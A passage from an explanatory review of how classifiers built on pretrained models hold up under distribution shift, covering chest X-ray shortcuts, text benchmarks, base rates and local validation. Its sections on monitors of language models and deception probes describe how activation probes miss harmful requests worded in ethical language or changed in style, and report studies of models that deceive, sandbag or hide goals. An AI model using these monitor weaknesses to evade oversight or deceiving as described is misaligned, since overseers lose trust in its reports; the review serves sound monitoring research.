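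### Children and patients without chest tubes

A good average at a new hospital can hide poor results for some of its patients, as in Salaudeen and colleagues' X-ray experiment, where models that were better overall did worse on a large subset. Children are an obvious group to check. In Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues' study, networks trained and tested on X-rays of Vietnamese children gained nothing measurable from DINOv3. At 512 pixels, all five combinations of network and pretraining scored within half a point of one another. But with only 1,397 test images, each score was uncertain by about two points either way, so the study could have missed a gain as small as the one in adults.

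Li, Dapamede and colleagues found a much larger gap among patients with a small pneumothorax. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest tube, which shows on the X-ray. In the labelled data, 74% of patients with a pneumothorax had a tube, compared with 11% of the other patients. A rule that reported a pneumothorax whenever it detected a tube would be right for 81% of the images without using any information about the lungs.

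The linear probes evidently used this shortcut. On images with a tube, the probe for one encoder, MedImageInsight, found 96.7% of the small pneumothoraces. On images without a tube, the probes for all eight encoders did no better than random guessing. Fine-tuning helped somewhat, raising the share found on images without a tube to 72.0% for MedImageInsight and 58.6% for Ark+. The researchers had balanced the number of patients with and without a pneumothorax, but not the number with tubes in each group, so the presence of a tube still helped predict the label.

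Broad pretraining did not correct a bias in the labelled data, which is the kind of failure the third view predicts. The failure would be worst at a hospital that used the classifier on newly arrived patients, few of whom would have a tube yet.

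## Text classifiers and monitors of language models

Almost every current text classifier starts from a model pretrained on unlabelled text, so the clearest comparisons with older designs date from a few years ago. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared BERT, RoBERTa and similar models with older designs on seven datasets. The older designs were a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order, and several networks built on word vectors, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers.

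One test applied sentiment classifiers trained on long amateur film reviews to short reviews by critics. BERT's accuracy fell from 91.8% to 87.6%, while a convolutional network's fell from 91.0% to 83.0% and a recurrent network's from 89.9% to 63.7%. BERT and the convolutional network were less than a point apart on the amateur reviews, so their accuracy there explains little of the difference between them on the critics' reviews.

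The older networks also benefited from unlabelled text, because their word vectors were trained on it. One set, GloVe, used about 840 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and BERT about 3 billion, so the amount of text can't explain BERT's advantage. Making BERT larger didn't reduce the accuracy it lost under shift, but RoBERTa, which had more pretraining data, usually did better. Some shifts hardly mattered for any design. When models trained on reviews of Chinese restaurants classified reviews of Japanese ones, none lost more than a point. *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* (Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral, 2022) compared ten models and found that the pretrained ones were less robust than older designs when the data were noisy.

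### Fine-tuned and prompted models on BOSS

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, argue that many earlier tests were too easy because the reference and shifted texts were very similar. For example, a T5 model fine-tuned on Amazon reviews scored higher on IMDb film reviews (92.7%) than on other Amazon reviews (90.9%). Their benchmark, BOSS, has five tasks, each with one reference dataset and three shifted ones. They chose shifted datasets whose text differed from the reference text and on which a fine-tuned model did badly. *GLUE-X*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), is a similar benchmark with 13 shifted test datasets.

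The next table gives accuracy on the three classification tasks in BOSS. The T5 models were trained on the full reference dataset, while gpt-3.5-turbo, a commercial language model of the time, was given only instructions. In the inference task, the classifier decides whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Task | Test data | Small fine-tuned T5 | Fine-tuned T5-3B | Prompted gpt-3.5-turbo |
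|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon reviews (reference) | 90.9 | 90.6 | 85.6 |
| | DynaSent, difficult sentences | 47.4 | 51.1 | 74.5 |
| | SemEval, tweets | 49.9 | 50.9 | 68.3 |
| | SST, film reviews | 75.2 | 74.1 | 77.0 |
| Toxicity | Civil Comments (reference) | 88.6 | 86.3 | 76.1 |
| | AdvCivil, altered comments | 50.7 | 60.8 | 80.6 |
| | Implicit Hate, tweets | 62.3 | 63.1 | 52.7 |
| | ToxiGen, machine-written text | 65.7 | 70.6 | 72.8 |
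| Inference | MNLI, mixed genres (reference) | 89.4 | 90.6 | 68.8 |
| | ANLI, written to fool models | 36.2 | 46.0 | 46.8 |
| | ContractNLI, contracts | 37.1 | 44.6 | 50.8 |
| | WANLI, machine-written text | 63.3 | 65.2 | 49.0 |

The fine-tuned models outperformed the prompted model on all three reference datasets, but the prompted model did better on most of the shifted ones. Yuan and colleagues conclude that developers should fine-tune a small model for familiar data and prompt a large one for unfamiliar data.

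The sentiment results support this best, as the prompted model leads by 27 points on DynaSent and 18 on tweets. But the choice of datasets exaggerates the contrast. The researchers preferred datasets on which a fine-tuned T5 did badly, so T5's low scores are partly a result of the selection, much as ImageNet-A is unusually hard for the ResNet-50 used to filter it.

The toxicity results are weak evidence because the mix of toxic and harmless comments differs so much between the datasets. T0-3B, another prompted model, scored 10.6% on Civil Comments and 80.9% on AdvCivil. LLaMA-7B, with some examples in its prompt, scored 89.7% on Civil Comments and 20.2% on AdvCivil. These scores suggest that T0-3B called almost everything toxic and LLaMA-7B called almost everything harmless. If so, a classifier that always answered "toxic" would match gpt-3.5-turbo on AdvCivil, and one that always answered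 "harmless" would beat the fine-tuned models on Civil Comments.

The same problem affects BOSS's evidence on accuracy on the line. Yuan and colleagues varied the models' size, training time and amount of labelled data, and found that shifted accuracy rose linearly with reference accuracy, as usual, for sentiment and most toxicity shifts. However, models with higher accuracy on Civil Comments had lower accuracy on AdvCivil. They attribute this to spurious features, which is possible, but a change in how often the models answered "toxic" would also raise one score and lower the other. On the inference task, accuracy on ANLI first fell and then recovered as accuracy on MNLI rose, perhaps because models first learned a shortcut, such as counting the words that two texts share, and only later learned the task.

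### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

When labels are available, small fine-tuned models still often outperform models that haven't been fine-tuned for the task. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) tested classifiers on 2,000 texts about political conflict. After fine-tuning, ConfliBERT, a specialised model with 110 million parameters, classified 79.7% of them correctly. The best prompted commercial model, Gemini Flash, scored 65.9%, and the best prompted open model, Qwen 2.5, scored 51.9%. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) sorted Reddit replies to misinformation by whether they expressed belief in it, corrected it or did neither. A fine-tuned RoBERTa had an average F1 score of 0.62, higher than every zero-shot method in the study, and its lead was largest on replies that expressed belief.

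How well prompted models classify text seems to depend on the type of label. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) found that nearly all its prompted models matched or beat a fine-tuned BERT-like model at recognising sentiment, but most did worse than the fine-tuned model at classifying genre and topic, where the categories follow specific guidelines. Ordinary text contains much more information about what makes a remark positive than about how one research team separates a news report from an opinion piece.

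Specialisation can also help when there are no labels for the task. In *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark of zero-shot text classifiers, the best general language model had an F1 score of 0.67. Qwen3-Reranker-8B, a smaller model designed to score how well a text matches a query, scored about 0.05 higher.

These results agree with those of BOSS on familiar data, but their scores don't separate familiar data from shifted data, so they don't show whether ConfliBERT or RoBERTa would keep its lead on texts from a new source. Several of the prompted models, including Qwen 2.5, date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

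### When the pretraining text may contain the test set

A test set is out of distribution for a fine-tuned classifier if it differs from the labelled data the classifier was trained on. A prompted model has no labelled data for the task, so a test set can only be new relative to its pretraining text, which few developers publish. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't tell which of their datasets were new to the large models. Apart from AdvCivil, which they made themselves, the shifted sets were already public, so gpt-3.5-turbo may have trained on them, which could explain part of its lead.

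The pretraining text may overlap with the test data by including a test review with its star rating, or the whole published dataset with its labels. Either can give the model the answer. A test review without its rating only makes the language familiar. Even if the pretraining text contains no test reviews, it may contain millions of similar ones, which is the domain contamination described earlier for images.

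Yuan and colleagues recommend testing on data published after the model's pretraining data ends, as Hou and colleagues did with recent single-cell datasets. This rules out copies of the test set but not domain contamination. Some studies don't check for contamination. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024), for example, explicitly assumes that its two benchmark datasets are new to the models.

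Researchers can avoid part of the problem by defining the shift relative to the labelled data used to build a classifier, regardless of what its pretraining text contained. This lets them test whether a classifier trained on one source works on another, but not whether it would work on a kind of text absent from the web.

### Three kinds of monitor

Companies that offer language models often use a separate classifier to flag harmful requests, harmful answers or conversations that need closer attention. One option is a moderation model, such as Llama Guard, which is a language model fine-tuned on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. Another is a general language model prompted with a description of what to flag.

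A linear probe costs much less because it reuses calculations that the monitored model has already made. As the model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. If $a_1, \dots, a_S$ are the activations at one layer for a text of $S$ tokens, the simplest probe averages them and computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot \bar a + b)}}, \qquad \bar a = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S} a_i,$$

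where $p$ is the estimated probability that the text needs flagging. Training changes only $w$ and $b$. A slightly more complex version, the attention probe, also learns how much weight to give each token.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared all three options in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They wanted to detect conversations in which a model's answer could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical or investment advice. They used GPT-4o to write training examples that varied in tone, length, language and style, and removed those that were too easy to classify from certain words. They then trained probes on the activations of one layer of Llama-3.3-70B.

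The six test sets came from other sources:

- 2,984 conversations from Anthropic's collection on helpful and harmless assistants;
- 1,513 prompts from Aya Redteaming, written to provoke harmful answers;
- 734 machine-written examples in which a model uses software tools;
- 604 medical transcripts;
- 540 texts about mental health;
- 86 dialogues between doctors and patients.

The best probes had an average ROC-AUC above 0.91, about the same as prompted or fine-tuned language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and used roughly a millionth of the compute. The fine-tuned models were trained on the same synthetic examples as the probes, and their results varied a lot between training runs. Prompted versions of Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B did best overall.

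With a threshold that flagged 1% of the low-stakes conversations by mistake, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model 55%. A simple calculation shows why an ROC-AUC above 0.9 doesn't guarantee more. Suppose that the scores of both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that their means are $d$ apart. For a false-positive rate $f$,

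$$\text{ROC-AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt 2}\right), \qquad \text{share caught} = \Phi\!\left(d - \Phi^{-1}(1-f)\right).$$

An ROC-AUC of 0.91 gives $d \approx 1.9$. The probe catches about 33% of cases if it wrongly flags 1% of the others, and about 85% if it wrongly flags 20%. McKenzie and colleagues therefore suggest using the probe as a low-compute filter and sending its uncertain cases to a language model. The combination matched the accuracy of some language models used alone, with a third to a half of the compute.

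The test was easier than real use in some ways. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test examples, so the labelling rule stayed the same when the text changed. The researchers also removed ambiguous cases and balanced the two classes. Aya Redteaming has prompts in several languages, but the training examples also varied in language, so the study isn't a clean test of unseen languages.

Hand-written prompts showed that the attention probe relied on some shortcuts. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" but not the same question without the word "emergency". It also missed requests that described a harmful aim in ethical language, such as "responsible money laundering".

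Adding 32 labelled examples from the test sources improved the probes significantly, and with more of them the probes overtook the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The fine-tuned language models didn't get these extra examples, so they might have improved as well.

### New policies, sources and formats

Moderation models also face concept shift, because platforms differ in what they count as harmful. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) tested existing models on a detailed set of categories for the gaming platform Roblox. Most scored poorly, including some that scored well on general safety tests, and a few had F1 scores below 30%. The paper's own model scored much higher, but its developers also designed the test.

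Models also differ in how well they handle each topic. *Poly-Guard* (2025) found large differences between risk categories and a general tendency to miss harmful text rather than flag harmless text. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single model has difficulty learning suitable boundaries for many kinds of threat at once. Its benchmark has 32,460 human-labelled samples in 15 unsafe categories. The paper's RouteGuard system, which sends each text to a specialised classifier, generalised better to new domains than strong existing models. This supports narrower classifiers, though each specialist is itself a moderation model for language-model use, not a small network without pretraining.

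Classifiers based on activations can lose far more performance on new distributions than McKenzie and colleagues' results suggest. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes trained to detect malicious requests were more than 98% accurate on new examples from their training datasets. On other datasets, their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points, and some were almost always wrong. The paper concludes that the probes had learned superficial patterns instead of harmfulness.

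The two studies used different measures, which may explain part of their disagreement. Accuracy depends on a threshold, while ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a change of format lowers every score by the same amount, a probe may classify all the malicious requests as harmless but still score them higher than the harmless ones. Its ROC-AUC would be unchanged, but its accuracy on a dataset of malicious requests would be zero. Someone who deploys the probe with its old threshold would see this loss of accuracy. McKenzie and colleagues had also taken more care to vary their training examples and remove telltale words.

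*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) compares Latent Guard, an activation-based classifier, with Llama Guard 3, a fine-tuned moderation model. Latent Guard did worse on ToxicChat, a set of conversations between users and a chatbot. It did particularly badly on OpenAI's moderation dataset with two of the underlying language models. The paper suggests that distribution shift is the likely cause. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) finds that long documents and conversations with many turns are also difficult for activation-based classifiers.

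### Probes for deception

Researchers also train probes to detect when a language model gives a deceptive answer. A common method is to instruct the model to be honest in some examples and to deceive in others, then train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The instruction and the deception nearly always occur together in such data, so the probe can learn to detect the instruction rather than the deception.

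*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a detector that separated deceptive answers given under instruction from truthful ones with a ROC-AUC of 0.90 to 1.00. For deceptive answers given without instruction, the ROC-AUC fell to between 0.53 and 0.72, where guessing would score 0.50. Because these uninstructed cases made up only 271 of 2,979 deceptive test answers from an 8-billion-parameter model and 122 of 2,928 from a 70-billion-parameter one, an overall score would have hidden most of the failure.

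*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) separated successful deception from failed attempts and similarly found that its probes detected when a model was working under deceptive instructions, even if its answer happened to be correct. Probes trained only on plainly worded examples failed after trivial changes of style, but adding examples in four other styles to the training data made them work on styles they hadn't been trained on.

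The failures seem to come from the labelled data rather than from information missing in the activations. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trained a probe on role-play and tested it on two sets about insider trading and one about sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. The researchers reduced the activations to the 100 directions that varied most in the role-play data. New probes trained on labels from each test set could still separate honest from deceptive answers using only those directions, so the role-play labels had led the original probe to use the wrong parts of the pretrained representation. This closely matches the third view, in which pretraining doesn't correct a bias in the labelled data.

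Researchers disagree about the remedy. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, recommend a separate probe for each type of deception. A single general probe improved ROC-AUC by only 0.032, while the best probe for each type improved it by 0.108. The larger gain is an upper limit because they chose the best probes after seeing the results, but tests on synthetic data suggest that a developer who knows the type in advance could reach it. *Telling FIBS* (2026) instead uses more flexible probes and a much more varied collection of falsehoods. It reports that these probes are highly effective on models that lie about a hidden goal, where earlier researchers had found probes ineffective.

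Even a probe that transfers well can miss most cases at a strict threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026) applied probes to the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed records of Gemini models using software tools. The probe for falsified information had a ROC-AUC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive records at a threshold that allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when the limit was 1%. Under the normal distributions assumed above, that ROC-AUC would give about 71% at the stricter threshold. The comparison is rough because false alarms were counted per turn and catches per record, but a few neutral turns with very high scores could explain the shortfall.

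### Training on a weaker model's labels

GPT-4o labelled the data for the high-stakes probes, but other developers may have only a weaker model to do this. A strong pretrained model trained on a weak model's labels can often become more accurate than the weak model, an effect called weak-to-strong generalisation. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) asked whether this still happens when the weak model labels unfamiliar data.

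They trained a weak model on correctly labelled data from one distribution and used it to label examples from another. A strong model then learned from those labels, and they tested it on the second distribution. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the strong model achieves,

$$\frac{\text{acc}_{\text{student}} - \text{acc}_{\text{weak}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{acc}_{\text{weak}}},$$

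where the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when it learns from correct labels. A negative value means that the student did worse than its supervisor.

On ordinary ImageNet images, the weak model scored 54.9%, the student 66.8% and the ceiling 74.5%, so the student recovered about 61% of the gap. On ImageNet-C, the student did worse than the weak model for 11 of 19 kinds of corruption. It also did slightly worse on FMoW's satellite images, scoring 25.7% against the weak model's 26.2%, although the student's pretrained model reached 59.7% with correct labels.

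Results were better for text. With plain training on the weak labels, the student outperformed its supervisor in all five shifted text settings, but on Amazon reviews the shift reduced the benefit. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained on labels from one with 1 billion, recovered 31% of the gap for familiar reviewers and 11% for new ones. For a pair of Qwen models, the figures were 53% and 30%. The two medical settings provide weaker evidence, because the weak model answered only 25.7% of the exam questions correctly.

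A likely reason for the failures is that a model's mistakes become more systematic on unfamiliar data. When a student model is trained on many labels from a weak model, random errors partly cancel out. But if the weak model mislabels nearly every foggy image in the same way, the student learns the mistake.

Jeon and colleagues reduced the problem by training several weak models and letting the strong model learn how much to weight each one's labels. With three weak models, the Llama student recovered 75% of the gap on new reviewers, and the FMoW student reached 29.5%, now above its supervisor but about 30 points below the ceiling.

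## Using these classifiers where errors are costly

The chance that a classifier's positive result is correct depends partly on how common positive cases are, so benchmark accuracy alone doesn't show how far to trust that result. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of sick patients (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 95% of healthy patients unflagged (its specificity). The table compares 10,000 patients at a specialist clinic with 10,000 in a screening programme.

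| | Clinic, 10% sick | Screening, 1% sick |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Sick patients missed | 100 | 10 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 450 | 495 |
| Share of flagged patients who are sick | 67% | 15% |
| Overall accuracy | 94.5% | 94.95% |

Overall accuracy is slightly higher in screening, yet most positive results there are wrong because so many of the people tested are healthy. Pretraining can't change how many healthy people are tested. A better representation could raise specificity, but at the same sensitivity, specificity would have to reach about 99.5% to bring the share of correct positives back to 67%. The problem is worse for a safety team monitoring a language model. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor with the original sensitivity and specificity raises about 560 alerts for each genuine one.

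### Correcting for a new base rate

If the only change is a label shift, Bayes' rule gives the correction. Let $\pi$ be the share of sick patients in the data used to calibrate the classifier and $\pi'$ the share at the new site. A stated probability $p$ should become $p'$, where

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

When the share of patients with the disease falls from 10% to 1%, the correction divides the odds by 11, so a predicted probability of 67%, or odds of 2 to 1, becomes 15%. This adjusts the probability to the new disease rate but doesn't make the classifier any better at distinguishing sick patients from healthy ones. A doctor who wants to act only when disease is more likely than not would now need an uncorrected probability of about 92%, and would miss more sick patients.

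A hospital can sometimes estimate $\pi'$ before it has any labels. If the classifier flags a share $q$ of patients, and its sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, then

$$\pi' = \frac{q - (1-\text{specificity})}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

In the screening programme $q$ is 5.85%, which gives the correct estimate that 1% of patients are sick. But if a new scanner has lowered specificity to 94%, the hospital will flag 6.84% of patients and estimate that 2.2% are sick, more than double the true share. Local labels are the only reliable way to detect such a change. They also allow ordinary recalibration, which fine-tuned foundation models still needed in the tests by Roschewitz and colleagues.

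### How many local labels are enough

A hospital can put an upper limit on a classifier's error rate by testing it on a random sample of the hospital's own cases. If the true error rate is $e$, the chance of finding no errors in $n$ independent cases is $(1-e)^n$. With $e = 1\%$, this chance falls below 5% at 299 cases, so a hospital that finds no errors in 299 cases can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. Each error in the sample raises the number of cases needed for the same limit.

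| Errors found | Cases needed to show a rate below 5% | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 |

The cases have to be independent, so a hundred patches from one slide count for little more than one patch. A limit on the overall error rate is also a weak guarantee when disease is rare. In the screening programme, a classifier that labelled everyone healthy would have an error rate of only 1%.

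Sensitivity has to be measured on sick patients. If the true figure is about 90%, a hospital needs roughly 140 sick patients to estimate it to within 5 percentage points, and would have to label about 14,000 patients from a screening programme to find that many. Checking only the flagged patients takes much less labelling and shows how many positive results are right, but it doesn't show how many sick patients the classifier missed. If the hospital also labels 1,000 of the 9,415 unflagged patients, it should expect to find about one missed case, too few for a useful estimate. It may therefore have to add known cases from its records, though these may be easier to recognise than the ones it would otherwise miss.

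Lenders have a different problem, since they learn whether applicants repay only if they approve the loan. If a classifier wrongly rejects a certain kind of applicant, the lender never gets the labels that would expose the mistake. One remedy is to approve a small random share of the applicants the classifier would reject, and accept the losses as the cost of testing it.

The sample sizes above apply separately to every site and subgroup. A pooled sample of 1,000 patients from ten hospitals has only about 100 from each, so even a hospital where the classifier made no errors in the sample could have a true error rate of nearly 3%. The subgroups also need to be ones that could reveal a shortcut, since splitting results by age and sex might not have exposed the chest-tube shortcut described earlier. If 20 subgroups each have a separate 95% limit, about one of those limits may be too optimistic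 by chance.

The same labelled sample should be used to decide whether the foundation model is worth using at all. A fair test compares it, on the same cases, with a supervised model that specialists have tuned just as carefully. Butsko and colleagues' crop-mapping test came close to this.

Only the cases that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is more accurate. Suppose that, in 1,000 cases, the foundation model alone is right in 40 and the supervised model alone in 25. The foundation model leads by 1.5 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 1.6 points, so the supervised model may be just as good. If it is also cheaper to run and easier to inspect, the hospital has little reason to replace it.

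### Estimating accuracy without labels

Labels are expensive, so researchers have tried to predict accuracy from unlabelled data. One method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of validation cases above it equals the classifier's accuracy on those cases. If the classifier is right on 92% of validation cases, the threshold is set so that 92% of them exceed it. If only 80% of cases at a new hospital exceed that threshold, the predicted accuracy there is 80%. A second method, mentioned earlier, uses agreement between models.

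*ODP-Bench* compares ten such methods on 29 shifted test sets, using 1,444 trained models. It scores each method by the rank correlation between predicted and true accuracy across models. The table gives results for the two methods just described and shows how many of the ten scored above 0.7.

| Test set | Change | Confidence threshold | Agreement | Methods above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Noise, blur and other corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
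| ObjectNet | Background, rotation and viewpoint | 0.79 | 0.97 | 5 |
| iWildCam | Camera site | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| CelebA | Worst subgroup | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays | Worst subgroup | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

A negative score means that the models predicted to be better were usually worse, so choosing a tumour classifier for Camelyon17's new hospital by agreement would have been worse than choosing at random. Even a high score doesn't guarantee a good accuracy estimate for a single classifier, because a method can rank models perfectly and still overestimate all their accuracies by 20 points.

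*ODP-Bench* attributes the failures on subgroups mainly to spurious features. On CelebA, classifiers that use gender as a shortcut misclassify blond men with high confidence. As a control, *ODP-Bench* split PACS, a set of pictures in four styles, by class, which created groups without a strong spurious correlation. The methods again worked fairly well, which supports this explanation.

The best type of pretraining depended on the method. On PACS, the confidence method and two others ranked models better when the models had contrastive or CLIP pretraining rather than pretraining on labels. The agreement method worked best with models pretrained on labels. These methods may help a hospital decide which of several classifiers to test first when images are blurred or noisy, but they are least reliable when labels are biased, a problem that pretraining also fails to correct.

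### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A classifier can also refer a case to a person when the input is unlike its reference data. Researchers usually test the detector for such inputs on a mix of familiar images and images of other things. They set it to accept 95% of the familiar images and count how many of the others it also accepts.

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) found in *In or Out?* that many of these tests were flawed. They inspected 400 random images from each of the common test sets. An object from one of ImageNet's classes appeared in 59.5% of the supposedly unfamiliar Places images and 25.6% of the Textures images. A good detector accepts such images and is marked wrong for it. To replace these sets, they built NINCO, which has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image by eye.

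On NINCO, networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K's labels generally detected unfamiliar images better than networks trained only on ordinary ImageNet, even at similar accuracy. But models pretrained with CLIP and then fine-tuned did surprisingly badly, despite being among the most accurate on ImageNet. Even the best detector, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, accepted as familiar 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which resemble ImageNet's sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which resemble its bagels. Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested simple artificial images, and with the same detection method, a ConvNeXt network accepted every plain black image, which a broken or covered camera could easily produce.

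The method behind these results measures how far an image's representation $z$ is from typical ones. If $\mu$ is the average representation of the familiar data and $\Sigma$ describes how the data spread around it, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

$$(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu).$$

A difference counts for more in a direction where familiar data vary little. A difference of 4 scores 16 in a direction with a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.64 in a direction with a standard deviation of 5. Bitterwolf and colleagues used a version of this score with a separate average for each labelled class.

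Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, used the single average above, which needs no labels. They kept three DINOv3 models fixed, treated 200 ImageNet classes as familiar and used NINCO as the unfamiliar data. The ROC-AUC rose from 0.700 with the small model to 0.800 with the middle model and 0.908 with the large model. This is good evidence that better image-only pretraining helps, though DINOv3's pretraining data included ImageNet, which may have made the familiar images easier to recognise.

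Results for text are less consistent. Barkley and colleagues report a ROC-AUC of 0.903 with the largest Qwen3 model they tried and 0.791 with the much older BERT on CLINC150, which tests whether a system can recognise requests outside its intended range. On a second text benchmark, BERT scored slightly higher, with 0.965 against 0.951.

Fine-tuning may weaken a model's ability to detect unfamiliar images. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that untuned DINOv2 detected such images better than the other foundation models tested, and that fine-tuning it on ImageNet lowered its performance on three of four test sets. Two of the four were Places and Textures, so part of the decline may come from the fine-tuned model correctly recognising ImageNet objects in the test images. A hospital can avoid this risk by keeping a copy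 of the original encoder for detection and using the fine-tuned one for diagnosis.

*One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (2025) offers a rough guide to choosing that encoder. Across the pretrained models it tested, linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet accounted for 91% of the variation in how well they detected anomalies. A hospital would still have to check that this relationship holds for its own images.

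Even a good detector misses many unfamiliar inputs. If its scores follow the normal distributions assumed earlier for activation probes, a detector with a ROC-AUC of 0.908 catches about 59% of unfamiliar images when it refers 5% of familiar ones. In a programme with 10,000 patients, those unnecessary referrals add about 500 cases for doctors to read. The detector also can't help when the classifier gets a familiar-looking image wrong. An X-ray of a small pneumothorax without a chest tube looks much like other X-rays in the reference data, so a detector would probably accept it.

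### Monitoring after deployment

Scanners, patients and lending conditions change, so a classifier that passes its first tests may fail later. The easiest thing to monitor is the share of cases it flags. In the screening example, a hospital that tests 1,000 people a week should flag about 58, give or take 15. If specificity falls from 95% to 93%, the number rises to about 78, which the hospital would soon notice.

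A loss of sensitivity is much harder to notice. If sensitivity falls from 90% to 60%, the classifier detects 6 of the week's 10 sick patients instead of 9, so the number flagged falls by only 3, which is well within the normal variation. The hospital could miss a third of the cases it used to find without seeing any change in the total. To detect the loss, the hospital has to follow up unflagged patients, for example by matching them later against a cancer registry, or regularly run the classifier on a fixed set of known cases. The fixed set will reveal a change in the software but not in the patients.

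A supplier may update a foundation model's encoder that several products share. The new encoder can change the representation of every image, which makes an old threshold or calibration unreliable even if average accuracy improves. Hospitals should ask suppliers to keep each version fixed and to announce changes in advance, so that the hospitals can repeat their local tests before the update.

### Products that fail on the same cases

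A patient who gets a second opinion, or an applicant who tries a second lender, relies on the two decisions being partly independent. If both doctors or both lenders use products built on the same foundation model, a flaw in that model may affect both decisions. Researchers call the widespread use of one model algorithmic monoculture. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warns that it could lead to the same people being consistently and arbitrarily rejected, but says this isn't inevitable.

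*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) measures how much different classifiers' errors fall on the same people. It divides the share of people whom every classifier fails by the share expected if the errors were independent. If two lenders each wrongly reject 10% of applicants, and their errors are independent, 1% of applicants would be wrongly rejected by both. If the actual share is 4%, the ratio is 4.

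In the paper's experiments with credit and census data, the ratios were generally higher when classifiers trained on the same records than when they trained on different records from the same source. The average error rates were nearly identical, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the difference.

Sharing a foundation model had less consistent effects. For two tasks on photographs of faces, classifiers built on CLIP had fewer failures in common than networks trained from scratch, possibly because CLIP's broad pretraining made them less dependent on the oddities of one small dataset. For both images and text, linear probes on a shared model had more failures in common than fine-tuned versions of that model. But each classifier had a different task, such as detecting earrings or necklaces, so these results are only indirect evidence about two lenders that make the same decision.

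Results from language models point more towards shared failures. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

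Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms ranked applicants independently and at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random, around 20% got none. The 20% figure overstates the harm, because some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit, and good independent recruiters would have rejected them too.

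Classifiers can fail on the same cases just because those cases are hard, so a high rate of shared errors doesn't by itself show that they share a flaw. Suppose that two classifiers each have a 2% error rate on the easy half of cases and an 18% error rate on the hard half, for an average of 10%. If their errors are independent within each half, both fail on $(0.02^2 + 0.18^2)/2 = 1.64\%$ of cases, which is 1.64 times the 1% expected if their errors were independent across all cases.

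Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the leaderboard data, allowing for the difficulty of each question. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. However, they also show that this allowance can hide shared errors. They trained 40 random forests to predict people's incomes. When they analysed the forests alone, the errors looked independent, because the method treated any case that all the forests got wrong as hard. When they added other kinds of model, which got some of those cases right, the forests' shared errors became visible. If nearly every product uses similar foundation models, data on those products alone can't show whether they share a flaw.

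For a person whom every lender rejects, the cause makes little difference. It matters to a lender or safety team deciding whether a second model would help. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) gives some idea of how much. On yes-or-no forecasting questions, the errors of two agents built on the same model had a correlation of 0.68, and the errors of agents built on different models had a correlation of 0.40. With $N$ agents and an average correlation $\rho$, the equivalent number of independent agents is

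$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}.$$

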